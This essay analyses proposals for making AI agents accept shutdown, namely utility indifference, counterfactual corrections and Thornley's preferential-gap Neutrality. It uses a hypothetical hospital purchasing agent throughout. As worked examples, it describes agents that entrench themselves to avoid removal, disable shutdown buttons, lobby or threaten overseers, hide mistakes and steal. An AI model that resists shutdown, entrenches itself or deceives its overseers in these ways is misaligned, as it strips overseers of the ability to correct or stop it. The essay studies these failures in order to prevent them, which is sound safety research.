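The board needs to press the button for a fault that costs 40 but not for a false alarm, so its decision has to depend on how the agent behaves. A rule that protected this dependence would discourage the agent from entrenching itself, because once removing the agent costs 70, the board no longer presses the button for the same fault. To train an agent on such a rule, however, designers would have to specify which behaviour counts as a fault and how bad it is. They want an off switch partly because they may get that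 specification wrong.

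## Does utility indifference remove the incentive?

A rule that keeps the chance of somebody pressing the shutdown button constant forces the agent to manage its reputation. Utility indifference lets that chance vary and instead corrects the agent's utility, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. If the correction works, the agent gains nothing by making a press less likely.

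### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it had turned on people. A capable AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding in its plan, taking control would only add steps that could fail. It would probably leave the detonator alone, so the person could still use it.

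Designers can't set those two values equal by hand unless they know how much the AI values its plan, and its goals may be too complicated for them to work that out. Armstrong's method needs only access to the utility function. The designers pick a random event, such as a quantum measurement, and arrange for one of its outcomes to set off the explosives with very high probability. For each possible history up to the event, they compare the AI's expected utility after each outcome, and add a constant to its utility after the explosive outcome so that the two expected utilities match. If the AI expects 10 units after the other outcome and 2 after the explosive one, every future that follows the explosive outcome gets 8 extra units. The AI still ranks those futures in the same order, but no longer cares how likely the explosive outcome is.

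Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant. If the AI could predict that one outcome was impossible, the correction might require dividing zero by zero. A hospital board's decision is much less suitable because it depends on the cost of removing the agent, which the agent can change.

### A correction for the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their three-step model, in which the programmers may press a button between the agent's two actions. If the first action is $a$, the agent's utility is

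$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses,} \end{cases}$$

where $U_N$ is the normal utility, $U_S$ rewards shutting down, and the correction is

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

The first term gives the agent what it would expect without a button press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second subtracts what it expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press. If a run is worth 10 units and a shutdown 0, the correction is 10. If the designers had set the reward for shutdown at 25, the correction would be −15. In both cases, the agent expects 10 units whether or not the button is pressed, so the designers no longer have to find the right reward.

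Theorem 3 in the paper shows that the agent still shuts down when somebody presses the button. The correction depends only on the first action, so it is already fixed when the agent chooses its second action, and the agent makes that choice using $U_S$ alone.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. If nobody presses, the agent expects $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$. If somebody presses, it expects $\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$ plus the correction. The $U_S$ terms cancel and leave the same amount, so whatever the chance of a press,

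$$\mathbb{E}[U; a] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a].$$

The agent therefore ranks its actions by expected normal utility, given that nobody presses the button. By Theorem 5, until the agent learns whether somebody has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues $U_N$ and believes nobody will. It plans this way even if it can predict exactly when somebody will press the button.

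### Entrenchment that only affects the button

Without a correction, the hospital agent let the licence for the old scheduling program lapse, giving up 1 of its 10 units to make shutdown less likely. With the correction, it expects 9 units from letting the licence lapse and 10 from renewing it, so it renews. It would renew even if the lapse lowered the value of a run by only a thousandth of a unit. Utility indifference thus removes the agent's reason to sacrifice value for entrenchment whose only benefit is a lower chance of shutdown, even for very patient agents.

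Simulations support this. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes an agent that runs a car factory. At first, it earns 2 units of utility for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. When people no longer want petrol cars, they press a button, and from then on the agent loses 2 units for each petrol car. At each step, the agent can build 10 cars, or build 9 and lobby people to delay pressing the button. Without a correction, it lobbies, and if it is persuasive enough, people never press the button. With Holtman's version of the correction, it doesn't lobby at all, however persuasive it is.

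But indifference also gives an agent no reason to avoid entrenchment. Holtman also let the agent disable the button, and varied how many cars it could build while doing so. When disabling the button reduced production by 1 percent, the agent left it alone. When production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent between disabling the button and leaving it alone, and when production rose by 1 percent, it disabled the button. Holtman's remedy is to make the button harder to disable. For instance, the agent could need a steady stream of encrypted permission messages to keep running, so that disabling the button would require breaking the encryption or attacking the office that sends the messages.

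Designers would find it harder to make entrenchment expensive, because it is often the easy option, as with an unwritten manual.

### Entrenchment that helps with the task

Suppose the hospital agent can do its job slightly better by taking over the routine orders that keep the clerks in practice. A run is then worth 10.1 units instead of 10.0. If the board later shuts the agent down, the hospitals lose 40 units because nobody remembers how to order supplies. Suppose also that the designers included this loss in the shutdown utility.

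| | Clerks stay in practice | Skills fade |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Shutdown utility if the board presses | 0 | −40 |
| Correction | 10.0 | 50.1 |
| Total if the board presses | 10.0 | 10.1 |

The correction compensates the agent for the 40 units, so the agent lets the skills fade to gain 0.1. It would do so even if the hospitals stood to lose 4,000.

Under Theorem 6, the agent prefers whichever action is better by normal utility, however small the advantage and however much worse the action is by shutdown utility. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Even if the shutdown utility assigns a severe penalty when the machinery doesn't stop safely at the press of the button, the agent won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make it do so. Arbital's *Utility indifference* attributes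 this to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility in the correction, which means that whatever makes a shutdown go worse also makes the compensation larger.

The correction can therefore make an agent behave worse than it would without it. Suppose the board has a 37 percent chance of pressing the shutdown button whatever happens to the clerks. An uncorrected agent with the same two utilities expects 6.3 units if the clerks stay in practice and −8.4 if their skills fade, so it keeps them in practice. The corrected agent entrenches itself by letting their skills fade, because this slightly improves its work. If fading skills would cut the chance of a press to 1 percent, though, the uncorrected agent would expect 9.6 units from letting them fade, and would entrench itself to avoid shutdown.

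Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between their own requirements. They want the agent to pursue its normal goal until somebody presses the button, but also to build only systems that will obey the button. An agent that pursues only its normal goal won't sacrifice any of it to protect people's ability to shut it down later. They leave open how much an agent should be willing to sacrifice for this.

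### Entrenchment after good news

An indifferent agent can also have a reason to influence the button, because it plans as if nobody will press it. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, then the coin must have landed heads whenever nobody presses, so the agent expects 10. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the agent acts as if it did, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news.

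The same reasoning can lead an agent to entrench itself selectively. Suppose the hospital agent's goal counts deliveries, because its designers thought that more deliveries meant better service. A supplier may lift its limit on order sizes, with even odds. If it does, the agent can flood the wards with things nobody needs and gain 10 units. Otherwise it gains nothing. The board shuts the agent down with a chance of 0.9 after a flood and 0.1 otherwise. Given that nobody presses, the agent expects

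$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 1.$$

Most of the futures without a press are those in which the supplier kept its limit. Now suppose the agent can sign a contract that closes the hospitals' own ordering desk as soon as large orders begin. Removal becomes costly, but only after a flood, and the chance that the board then shuts the agent down falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The agent now expects

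$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 5.$$

The agent would give up almost 4 units to get this contract. It would do even better if it could also make itself easy to remove when the supplier keeps its limit. If the chance of a press in that case rose from 0.1 to 0.9, it would expect 9 units.

A hospital's board most needs to be able to shut the agent down when the agent is doing very well at a flawed goal, which is also when the agent has an incentive to be hard to remove. Soares and colleagues describe a more drastic case, in which the agent learns that people would shut it down in response to something it considers very good news, and so has a reason to modify those people.

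### Compensating for a blocked press

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem of managing the news. The agent would consider what it would have got if something had blocked the button press, instead of what it can infer from nobody having pressed the button.

Suppose that when the board presses, the hospital agent receives whatever it would have gained in the same circumstances if the press had been blocked. If the supplier lifts its limit, the agent gets 10 units whether or not the board presses. If the supplier keeps the limit, the agent gets nothing either way. The agent therefore expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 units with or without the contract, so it has no reason to sign.

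The compensation has to depend on the circumstances of each press. If the designers compensated every press with the average of 5 units, the agent would expect 3 units without the contract and 5 with it, so it would sign.

Armstrong's random event could also achieve this result. The hospitals' technicians could connect the button to the agent through a device that passes on nearly every press but blocks a few at random. An agent indifferent to what the device did would act as if the device always blocked the signal. Unlike the board's decision, the device's behavior gives no evidence about whether the supplier lifted its limit.

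Neither method protects the clerks' skills. With the press blocked, letting the skills fade would still be worth 10.1 units, compared with 10.0 for keeping the clerks in practice. Blocking the press removes the agent's incentive to entrench itself selectively, but the agent still has an incentive to accept any entrenchment that helps with the task.

Holtman's correction works case by case. If $x$ is the state of the world when people press the button, it is

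$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x).$$

Here $V_N(x)$ is what the agent could still gain from that state by pursuing its normal goal, and $V_S(x)$ is what it could gain by pursuing the goal it has after the button is pressed. This also avoids a practical problem with the 2015 version, where the expected utility given that nobody presses the button is undefined if the agent is certain that people will press it.

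Holtman simulated the coin and the arm with both corrections. Instead of building the usual 10 cars, the agent could gamble on building 20 or none, with an arm that pressed the button if the agent lost. With the 2015 correction, it gambled even when it had only a 30 percent chance of winning. With Holtman's correction, it refused any gamble with less than an even chance. At better odds it gambled and also built the arm, because the arm took no resources and the agent was indifferent to whether the arm pressed the button.

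The same design doesn't make the agent care what happens after the stop button is pressed. When Holtman's agent could build a second assembly line, it was indifferent between one that would respond to a stop signal and one that wouldn't, provided both took the same resources. Such an agent would presumably choose the second if it took slightly fewer resources.

### Other ways to achieve indifference

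Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sell drinks to people who wear them. The robot gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. One remedy is to base the reward for a drink on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification, which the robot can't influence.

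In the hospital example, the agent's reward would depend on whether the board would have pressed the button if the agent had followed a default policy, such as keeping the clerks' skills current. The agent would therefore gain nothing by influencing the real decision. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this method isn't useful if people want actual control over the agent, because the reward depends on a hypothetical press.

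Another remedy has a human check customers' ages at random. The robot's reward for drinks depends only on the checked cases, and the robot can't affect which cases those are. To keep the board in control, designers would need a similar event to stand in for a press. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's conditions, that event could be no more likely than the lowest chance of a press that the agent could bring about. If the agent can entrench itself until that chance is 1 percent, the event can have a probability of at most 1 percent.

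A third method makes an agent act as if an event could never happen by giving it a fixed reward whenever the event happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this works for events whose probability the agent can't affect. It would work for the random device, but not for the board's decision.

Arbital describes a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor in which the agent evaluates each action as if something outside the situation had determined whether the shutdown button is pressed. The agent therefore has no incentive to link the button to good or bad news. However, it might treat the real world as nearly impossible, because there the button and the news are connected.

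Indifference also may not last. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent with one of their corrections would neither gain nor lose by deleting it, and they suggest a slight change to the formula so that the agent would lose by deleting it. Holtman proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with his correction has a reason to protect its shutdown goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists stable indifference as an unsolved design problem, citing the 2015 paper. Even if its indifference were perfectly stable, the agent could still gain 0.1 units by letting the clerks' skills fade.

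### Influencing the people who hold the button

Holtman's corrected agent doesn't lobby in the first car factory, but it sometimes does in a second one. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman lets people replace the agent's goal. If the agent keeps building petrol cars for three steps after the change, they attack the factory and disable the equipment that makes those cars.

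To work out its compensation, the agent calculates how well it would have done by ignoring the new goal. In that imagined future, people attack it, although in reality it would obey the new goal and no attack would happen. The agent can put off the imagined attack by persuading people to delay changing its goal. It therefore lobbies in the real world if it has moderate lobbying power, but not if it has very little or a great deal.

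The hospital agent could have a similar reason to entrench itself. Suppose it plans for a future in which the board presses the button and nothing happens. The board would then tell suppliers to refuse the agent's orders, leaving it with 4 of its 10 units. The agent expects 7.8 units if the chance of a press is 37 percent, and 9.9 if it entrenches itself until that chance falls to 1 percent. It doesn't care about the button, but it has a reason to make the board reluctant to press it. The 2015 version avoids this problem because it considers only futures in which nobody presses the button. Changing the design to stop the agent from managing the news can thus bring back some strategic entrenchment.

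Holtman's later *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes such agents more simply, by separating the real world from the imagined world in which the agent plans. The button stops the agent in the real world but has no effect in the imagined one, so the agent has no direct incentive to protect itself from the button. An indirect incentive can remain. For example, an agent built to make as many paperclips as possible might threaten people to make them help, and the threat would work better if the agent first kept them away from the button. Holtman advises overseers to watch for this and press the button in time.

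Being indispensable would also give an agent leverage. If the hospital agent wants a bigger purchasing budget, the board will find it harder to refuse once the wards can't run without it. An agent could want that leverage even if it placed no value on avoiding shutdown.

An indifferent agent might also use up the hospitals' fallback for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Holtman warns that an agent that is indifferent to the signal from a control terminal may still take the terminal apart for its metal. Similarly, an agent that needs money for supplies might spend the clerks' training budget. Holtman's solution for the terminal is to make sure the agent can always get the same resources more easily elsewhere. The hospitals could put the training budget in an account that the agent can't use.

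### Why the agent doesn't prepare a handover

A handover is useful only if the agent stops, and an indifferent agent plans as if it never will. Suppose writing a manual takes 0.5 units of effort, and nobody needs the manual while the agent runs. The agent expects to lose 0.5 units and gain nothing, so it doesn't write the manual, even if it knows that the board will shut it down next week.

Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government office that keeps paying out solar panel grants until the day the policy changes, even though its staff know that the change is coming and that the grants don't work. Many companies likewise tell project teams to ignore the risk of cancellation. Such a team doesn't waste money lobbying managers to keep the project alive, which helps the managers stay in control. But the team also has no reason to prepare for somebody else to take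 over.

In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent's electric car equipment will break unless the agent gives up one petrol car to protect it. The uncorrected agent protects the equipment because it expects to need it after people press the button. The corrected agent doesn't, so it builds electric cars for three steps after the press, until the equipment breaks, and then can build nothing. In another simulation, the corrected agent stops work just before the press to install better petrol car equipment, which it never uses.

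This blindness isn't always bad for the hospitals. In the earlier example, writing a manual lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 units now but prevents errors later. An indifferent agent with a discount factor of 0.99 expects the full gain of 9.9 units, so it writes the manual. An uncorrected agent that faces a 37 percent chance of shutdown at each step expects to gain only about 0.17 units, less than the 0.5 it would lose, so it doesn't. Because an indifferent agent plans for the long term, it can produce useful records, but it can also set up a ten-year single-supplier contract that only it knows how to manage.

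Designers could reward a good handover in the shutdown utility. After the board pressed the button, the agent would do its best to train new clerks and write down what it knew. But it would start only then, when the experienced clerks had already left. That might be enough if the board wanted to replace a sound agent over a year. It wouldn't help a board that had found unexplained orders and wanted the agent to stop at once, and such a board might not trust the agent to train anybody.

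Holtman proposes a penalty to restore some of the agent's preparation for a press. The agent loses 10,000 units whenever its prospects under the goal it would have after a press fall below a minimum. The correction doesn't cancel the penalty, because the penalty also counts in the imagined future that determines the agent's compensation. With the penalty, the simulated agent gives up the petrol car and protects its electric car equipment. Holtman adds a sixth requirement to the five from 2015, that the agent should maintain whatever it needs to do at least a minimally successful job after a press.

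That requirement is about the agent's own equipment, and Holtman says the aim wasn't necessarily to protect the wider environment. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a newer way to make agents accept shutdown, credits Carey and Everitt with adding the separate requirement that shutdown not harm people. A hospital agent with Holtman's penalty might preserve its own ability to cancel orders safely after someone presses the button, while the clerks forget how to place orders.

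## Do incomplete preferences remove the incentive?

An agent with utility indifference plans as if nobody will ever shut it down, so it ignores what happens to the hospitals after a shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes training agents to take shutdown into account when they plan, but to have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. These agents would still care what they achieve in either case.

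### Preferential gaps

In this proposal, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first over the second. It lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

An agent has incomplete preferences if it has at least one preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that remains after some improvement or worsening of one of them. Thornley points out that you might have no preference between working as an accountant and working as a clown at certain salaries, and still have none if one of the salaries rose by a dollar. This differs from indifference. If two envelopes each hold three dollar bills, you don't mind which you get, but you would choose either one over the other if it held an extra dollar.

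A useful agent with no gaps in its preferences can't be indifferent to shutdown in every case. Suppose the hospital agent prefers a long run worth 3 units to a long run worth 2, and is indifferent between the 2-unit run and some short run. It must then prefer the 3-unit run to the short one, which gives it a reason to avoid an early shutdown. Thornley's Second Theorem rests on this reasoning. An agent with gaps can prefer the 3-unit run to the 2-unit run and still have no preference between either of them and the short run.

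### From POST to Neutrality

A trajectory is a possible life of the agent. Its length is the number of steps before the agent receives the shutdown signal, so replacing an agent without sending the signal doesn't shorten its trajectory. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent has many preferences between trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths.

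One objection to POST is that an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one picks between them at random, so it might resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed lengths. Resisting might give it a 99 percent chance of a longer life and allowing shutdown only 1 percent, but both lengths remain possible either way. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never learn from evidence that it was wrong, and might accept ruinous bets against that length.

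The answer therefore depends on how the agent chooses between options that make the same lengths possible with different probabilities. If an ice cream shop picked your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you had no preference between the flavours, you would not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel towards one of them. Thornley expects competent agents to refuse such offers too, partly because training would discourage accepting them. A coffee-fetching robot would waste its user's money if it bribed the barista to hand it a particular one of two identical cups.

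From POST, this condition and a few others about consistent choice, Thornley derives Neutrality, which means that the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between trajectory lengths. Let $u_l(X)$ be the utility the agent expects from option $X$ if its life turns out to have length $l$. A neutral agent chooses $X$ over $Y$ whenever

$$u_l(X) \geq u_l(Y) \text{ for every possible length } l,$$

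with a strict inequality for at least one length. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the condition.

### When resisting shutdown has a cost

Thornley illustrates this with a misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in the first step and has a 10 percent chance of reaching a second step, where it would make 2 more. If it resists, it makes none in the first step but has a 90 percent chance of reaching the second, where it would make 2.

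Allowing shutdown gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips, and resisting gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent compares lives of the same length. It allows shutdown because doing so makes more paperclips at either length, 1 rather than 0 in a one-step life and 3 rather than 2 in a two-step life.

The general condition behind this result is that for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for the agent at every trajectory length and better at one or more. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists when this condition holds, provided it never picks an option when it prefers another one on offer. He thinks almost all situations meet the condition, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals.

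This argument is strong when avoiding shutdown would require the agent to guard a button or copy itself to a hidden server. It applies less well to entrenchment, because the agent can often save effort by letting the fallback value fall.

### Four plans for the hospital agent

Suppose the hospital agent will run for either one step or two, and cares only about its payoff while it runs. It has four possible plans. It can maintain the hospitals' fallback. It can destroy the manuals, which takes effort and makes its own work worse. It can take over the remaining staff's work because it is faster than they are. Or it can do something that affects only the chance of shutdown, such as closing an unused ordering account that only the hospitals would ever need.

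| Plan | Payoff in a one-step life | Total payoff in a two-step life | Chance of a second step | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fallback | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Destroy the manuals | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 90% | 3.7 |
| Take over the staff's work | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 90% | 5.7 |
| Close the account | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 90% | 4.7 |

An agent that maximised its expected total would destroy the manuals rather than keep the fallback. A neutral agent rejects that plan because it yields 1 unit less at either length, and would reject it even if destroying the manuals made a second step almost certain. Neutrality therefore removes the incentive for strategic entrenchment when it makes the agent's work worse.

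But a neutral agent must take over the staff's work, since that gives it 1 unit more at either length. It would make the same choice if the staff's skills had no effect on shutdown, so this is by-product entrenchment. A neutral agent that cares only about its own payoff would let every clerk fall out of practice for any gain, however small.

Neutrality doesn't settle whether the agent closes the account, because the payoffs at each length are the same either way. The agent may choose at random. That is better than always choosing entrenchment, as a maximiser would, but random choices can add up when they are hard to reverse. If the agent decides each year with even odds whether to keep the account open, the chance that it is still open after five years is about 3 percent. A neutral agent has no reason to make the effort of reopening it unless doing so improves its work.

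Designers can break such ties with a small deterrent. Thornley suggests that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting shutdown would help, since it would make resistance slightly worse for the agent in more situations. Compared with keeping the fallback, a maximiser gains 1.2 units by closing the account and 2.2 by taking over the staff's work, so a fine would have to exceed those gains to stop it. Any fine would stop a neutral agent from closing the account, and a fine of just over 1 unit would stop it from taking over the staff's work. But designers can only fine behaviour they recognise, and closing an unused account looks like routine maintenance.

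### Planning for a life of uncertain length

Neutrality also says nothing when one option is better in a short life and another in a long one. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. An agent that couldn't make such investments would be of little use, so Thornley adds conditions that yield a stronger principle, Neutrality+. It tells the agent to choose $X$ over $Y$ whenever

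$$\sum_l u_l(X) > \sum_l u_l(Y).$$

The agent adds up the utility it expects at each length and ignores how its choice affects how likely each length is. Here, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. Designers can rescale the utilities for different lengths to make the agent plan with whatever chances of shutdown they like. The agent then acts as if it were certain that it couldn't change those chances, although its beliefs about them can be accurate.

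Thornley counts this as an advantage over utility indifference. An agent with Neutrality+ gives some weight to outcomes in which it is shut down soon, so it can also care about what state it leaves the hospitals in.

Under utility indifference, the hospital agent let the clerks' skills fade to gain 0.1 units, even though the hospitals would then lose 40 units in a shutdown. An agent with Neutrality+ whose goal includes this loss keeps the clerks in practice if it plans for a shutdown probability above about 0.25 percent. If its goal covers only the orders it places itself, it has no reason to preserve the clerks' ability to place orders after a shutdown.

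The planned chance of shutdown also affects whether the agent keeps records. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a planned chance of 1 percent per step, the agent writes the manual because it expects this to take 0.5 units and save 4.9, but it doesn't write the manual if the planned chance is 37 percent.

### A factory on top of the button

Thornley discusses a case in which a neutral agent blocks shutdown by accident. An agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent puts all its resources into making paperclips, and no other site would yield more paperclips at any trajectory length, so the condition that resistance is costly fails.

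Thornley considers this a minor problem, because the agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. He proposes setting up several ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance. If the agent had a 10 percent chance of blocking each of five independent mechanisms, its chance of blocking all five would be 1 in 100,000.

This remedy doesn't work for entrenchment. Extra shutdown mechanisms protect against a switch that fails, but the hospitals' switches all work. The hospitals' technicians could install a switch in the data centre, arrange to revoke the agent's passwords, and give the regulator its own button. Using any of these would still leave the hospitals without the agent, and they would lose 70 units if the skills and records are gone. The board would still have only a 1 percent chance of wanting to use any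 of them.

The factory also stands on the button only by coincidence, so moving the button would solve the problem. No similar change would let the clerks keep their skills while the agent does all their work.

Several fallbacks would be a better counterpart to several switches. They could include practised clerks, a second ordering program and an agreement with a neighbouring hospital group, but they would also need to be independent. The clerks and the second program could easily decline together, because both fall out of use when the agent does the work. A mechanism that switched the agent off at one hospital at a time might also help, if the few remaining clerks could cover a single site.

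Thornley is more concerned about agents that create other agents. If the hospital agent copies itself to get more done, the copies will also be neutral. Creating a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a new training process, which people could watch for. In the forum discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a paper on training neutral agents, someone concedes in a reply that POST alone gives no guarantee here, since an agent will create helpers if doing so looks good enough at every trajectory length. The hospital agent might set up a neutral helper on every ward. Each helper would allow shutdown, but the staff would forget how to do the task it took over.

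### When survival is good news

A neutral agent may also resist if it would learn something from surviving. In another of Thornley's examples, the paperclip agent believes that if it resists and is still running at the second step, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips there instead of 2. Resisting still produces fewer paperclips in a one-step life (0 instead of 1), but it now produces more in a two-step life (10 instead of 3), so neutrality no longer requires the agent to allow shutdown.

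Thornley doubts that this will matter much. Surviving without resisting would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent carry on. An agent that survived after putting very little effort into resistance would also have better evidence of its power than one that had tried hard. In his example, surviving after a feeble attempt would lead the agent to expect 11 paperclips, so it prefers the feeble attempt. That attempt raises its chance of a second step only from 10 to 10.01 percent. As the agent learns how powerful it is, it also learns less from surviving.

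Entrenchment can produce the same pattern of payoffs without any uncertainty about power, because it gives the hospital agent leverage over its budget. Suppose destroying the manuals still lowers the agent's first-step payoff from 2 to 1, but a bigger budget raises its second-step payoff from 3 to 6. Destroying the manuals then gives the agent 1 unit in a short life and 7 in a long one, while keeping them gives it 2 and 5. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, but Neutrality+ favours destroying the manuals by 8 to 7 if the two lengths have equal weight. The agent would destroy them to get the bigger budget, and doing so would also lower its chance of being shut down. Thornley's point about feeble attempts doesn't remove this incentive, because a feeble attempt at entrenchment would bring no leverage.

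Agents with Neutrality+ also manage the news, as indifferent agents can. In Thornley's example, a money-making agent can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown after good news. The robot raises the amount the agent expects to make if it lives longer from $2.50 to $3.33, and doesn't change the amount it expects to make if it is shut down earlier. The agent builds the robot if doing so is free, but not if it costs $1.

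The hospital agent whose goal counts deliveries would also sign the contract that closes the hospitals' ordering desk as soon as large orders begin. The contract raises the number of units the agent expects from a long life from 1 to 5, and the agent expects none from a short life with or without it. If the agent has to pay for the contract whether its life is long or short, and gives the two cases equal weight, it will pay up to 2 units. The indifferent agent would have paid almost 4.

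Thornley argues that an agent can manage the news only if it binds itself in advance. Once the good news has arrived, a neutral agent won't use resources to resist shutdown, so it must build a robot or something similar beforehand to resist for it. Building one also takes resources, which gives the agent a reason not to do it. He also expects that an agent able to bind itself using few resources would mostly commit to shutting down after anything but the best news, which is fairly harmless.

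The agent's need to bind itself is less of an obstacle to entrenchment, because signing contracts is part of a purchasing agent's job and a closed ordering desk stays closed without further effort. The harmless commitment that Thornley describes may also be unavailable, because the hospital agent would need a way to shut itself down whenever the supplier kept its limit, and the board may not have given it one.

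For related reasons, neutral agents violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four consistency conditions. In principle, somebody could exploit this with a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off. An agent might modify its own preferences to avoid such trades, and could stop being neutral as a result. Thornley expects this modification to be difficult for the agent, to have downsides for it, and to be easy for people to notice.

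### Cheap and overt resistance

According to Thornley, any deliberate resistance that remains would use few resources and be done openly. An agent usually hides what it is doing so that people won't stop it, but a neutral agent won't spend resources to avoid being stopped. If it can build its robot in secret for $1, with a 1 percent chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 99 percent chance, it builds the robot openly. People can then switch the agent off and retrain it.

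This would help the hospitals' board, because a neutral agent has no reason to spend effort hiding that manuals are unwritten or making badly trained backups look competent. An auditor who asked it how well the hospitals would manage without it should be more likely to get an honest answer, and could ask while the removal cost was still 10.

But overt resistance is reassuring only if the board acts on it while it still can. In most of the hospital examples, entrenchment is already overt, but it looks like saving money, so nobody may object until the agent is too hard to remove.

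A neutral agent may also hide things for other reasons. A commenter on Thornley's earlier account of the proposal objects that agents may often avoid shutdown as a side effect of tricking people or hiding things from them. The hospital agent might hide an expensive mistake because the finance director would otherwise cut its budget. If hiding the mistake raises the agent's payoff at every trajectory length, Neutrality requires the agent to hide it, even though this also stops the board from learning about the fault.

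Neutral agents can be reckless as well. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, it has a 99 percent chance of reaching a second step, where it earns another $100. If it steals, that chance is 1 percent. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. A neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether there is one step or two.

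He replies that the agent lets people shut it down afterwards. They can then retrain it to dislike theft and try again, as often as they need to. Neutrality would thus give people many chances to get an agent's goals right, rather than one.

By-product entrenchment threatens that reply, because people must take the hospital agent out of service or run a substitute before they can retrain it. A neutral agent that has taken over the staff's work may cut corners that a more cautious agent would avoid for fear of shutdown, and the board will then tolerate all but the worst of the resulting faults. The board can retrain the agent freely only while it has another way to run the hospitals.

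### Training agents to be neutral

One strength of the proposal is that researchers can test it by training agents. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. An agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds, and earns less for choosing a trajectory length that it has already chosen often. In round $i$, its reward is

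$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $c$ is the value of the coins the agent collects, $m is the most it could have collected in a life of that length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $a$ is the number of times it has already chosen this length. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the agent chose the longer of two lengths in both of its first two rounds, the scheme multiplies its third-round reward by 0.9 if it chooses the longer length again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the shorter one. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing between the lengths at random and then collecting as much as it can.

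Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in a grid world with coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The agents learned to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs and to collect coins well whichever length they chose. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues then tested whether more capable agents would behave the same way in new settings. They trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 grids with unfamiliar designs.

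Cullen and colleagues scored how randomly an agent chose between lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split between two. On the test grids, agents with ordinary rewards scored 0, and DReST agents scored about 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. The DReST agents also collected 74 percent of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the ordinary agents. The researchers suspect that the randomness kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

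The first version of the paper also included an experiment with a small language model. On 100 prompts that offered it a chance to influence a human overseer, the model did so 91 percent of the time after ordinary training and 47 percent after DReST. But the researchers later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their language-model results. In October 2026 they published new experiments with four larger models, in which they randomised the order.

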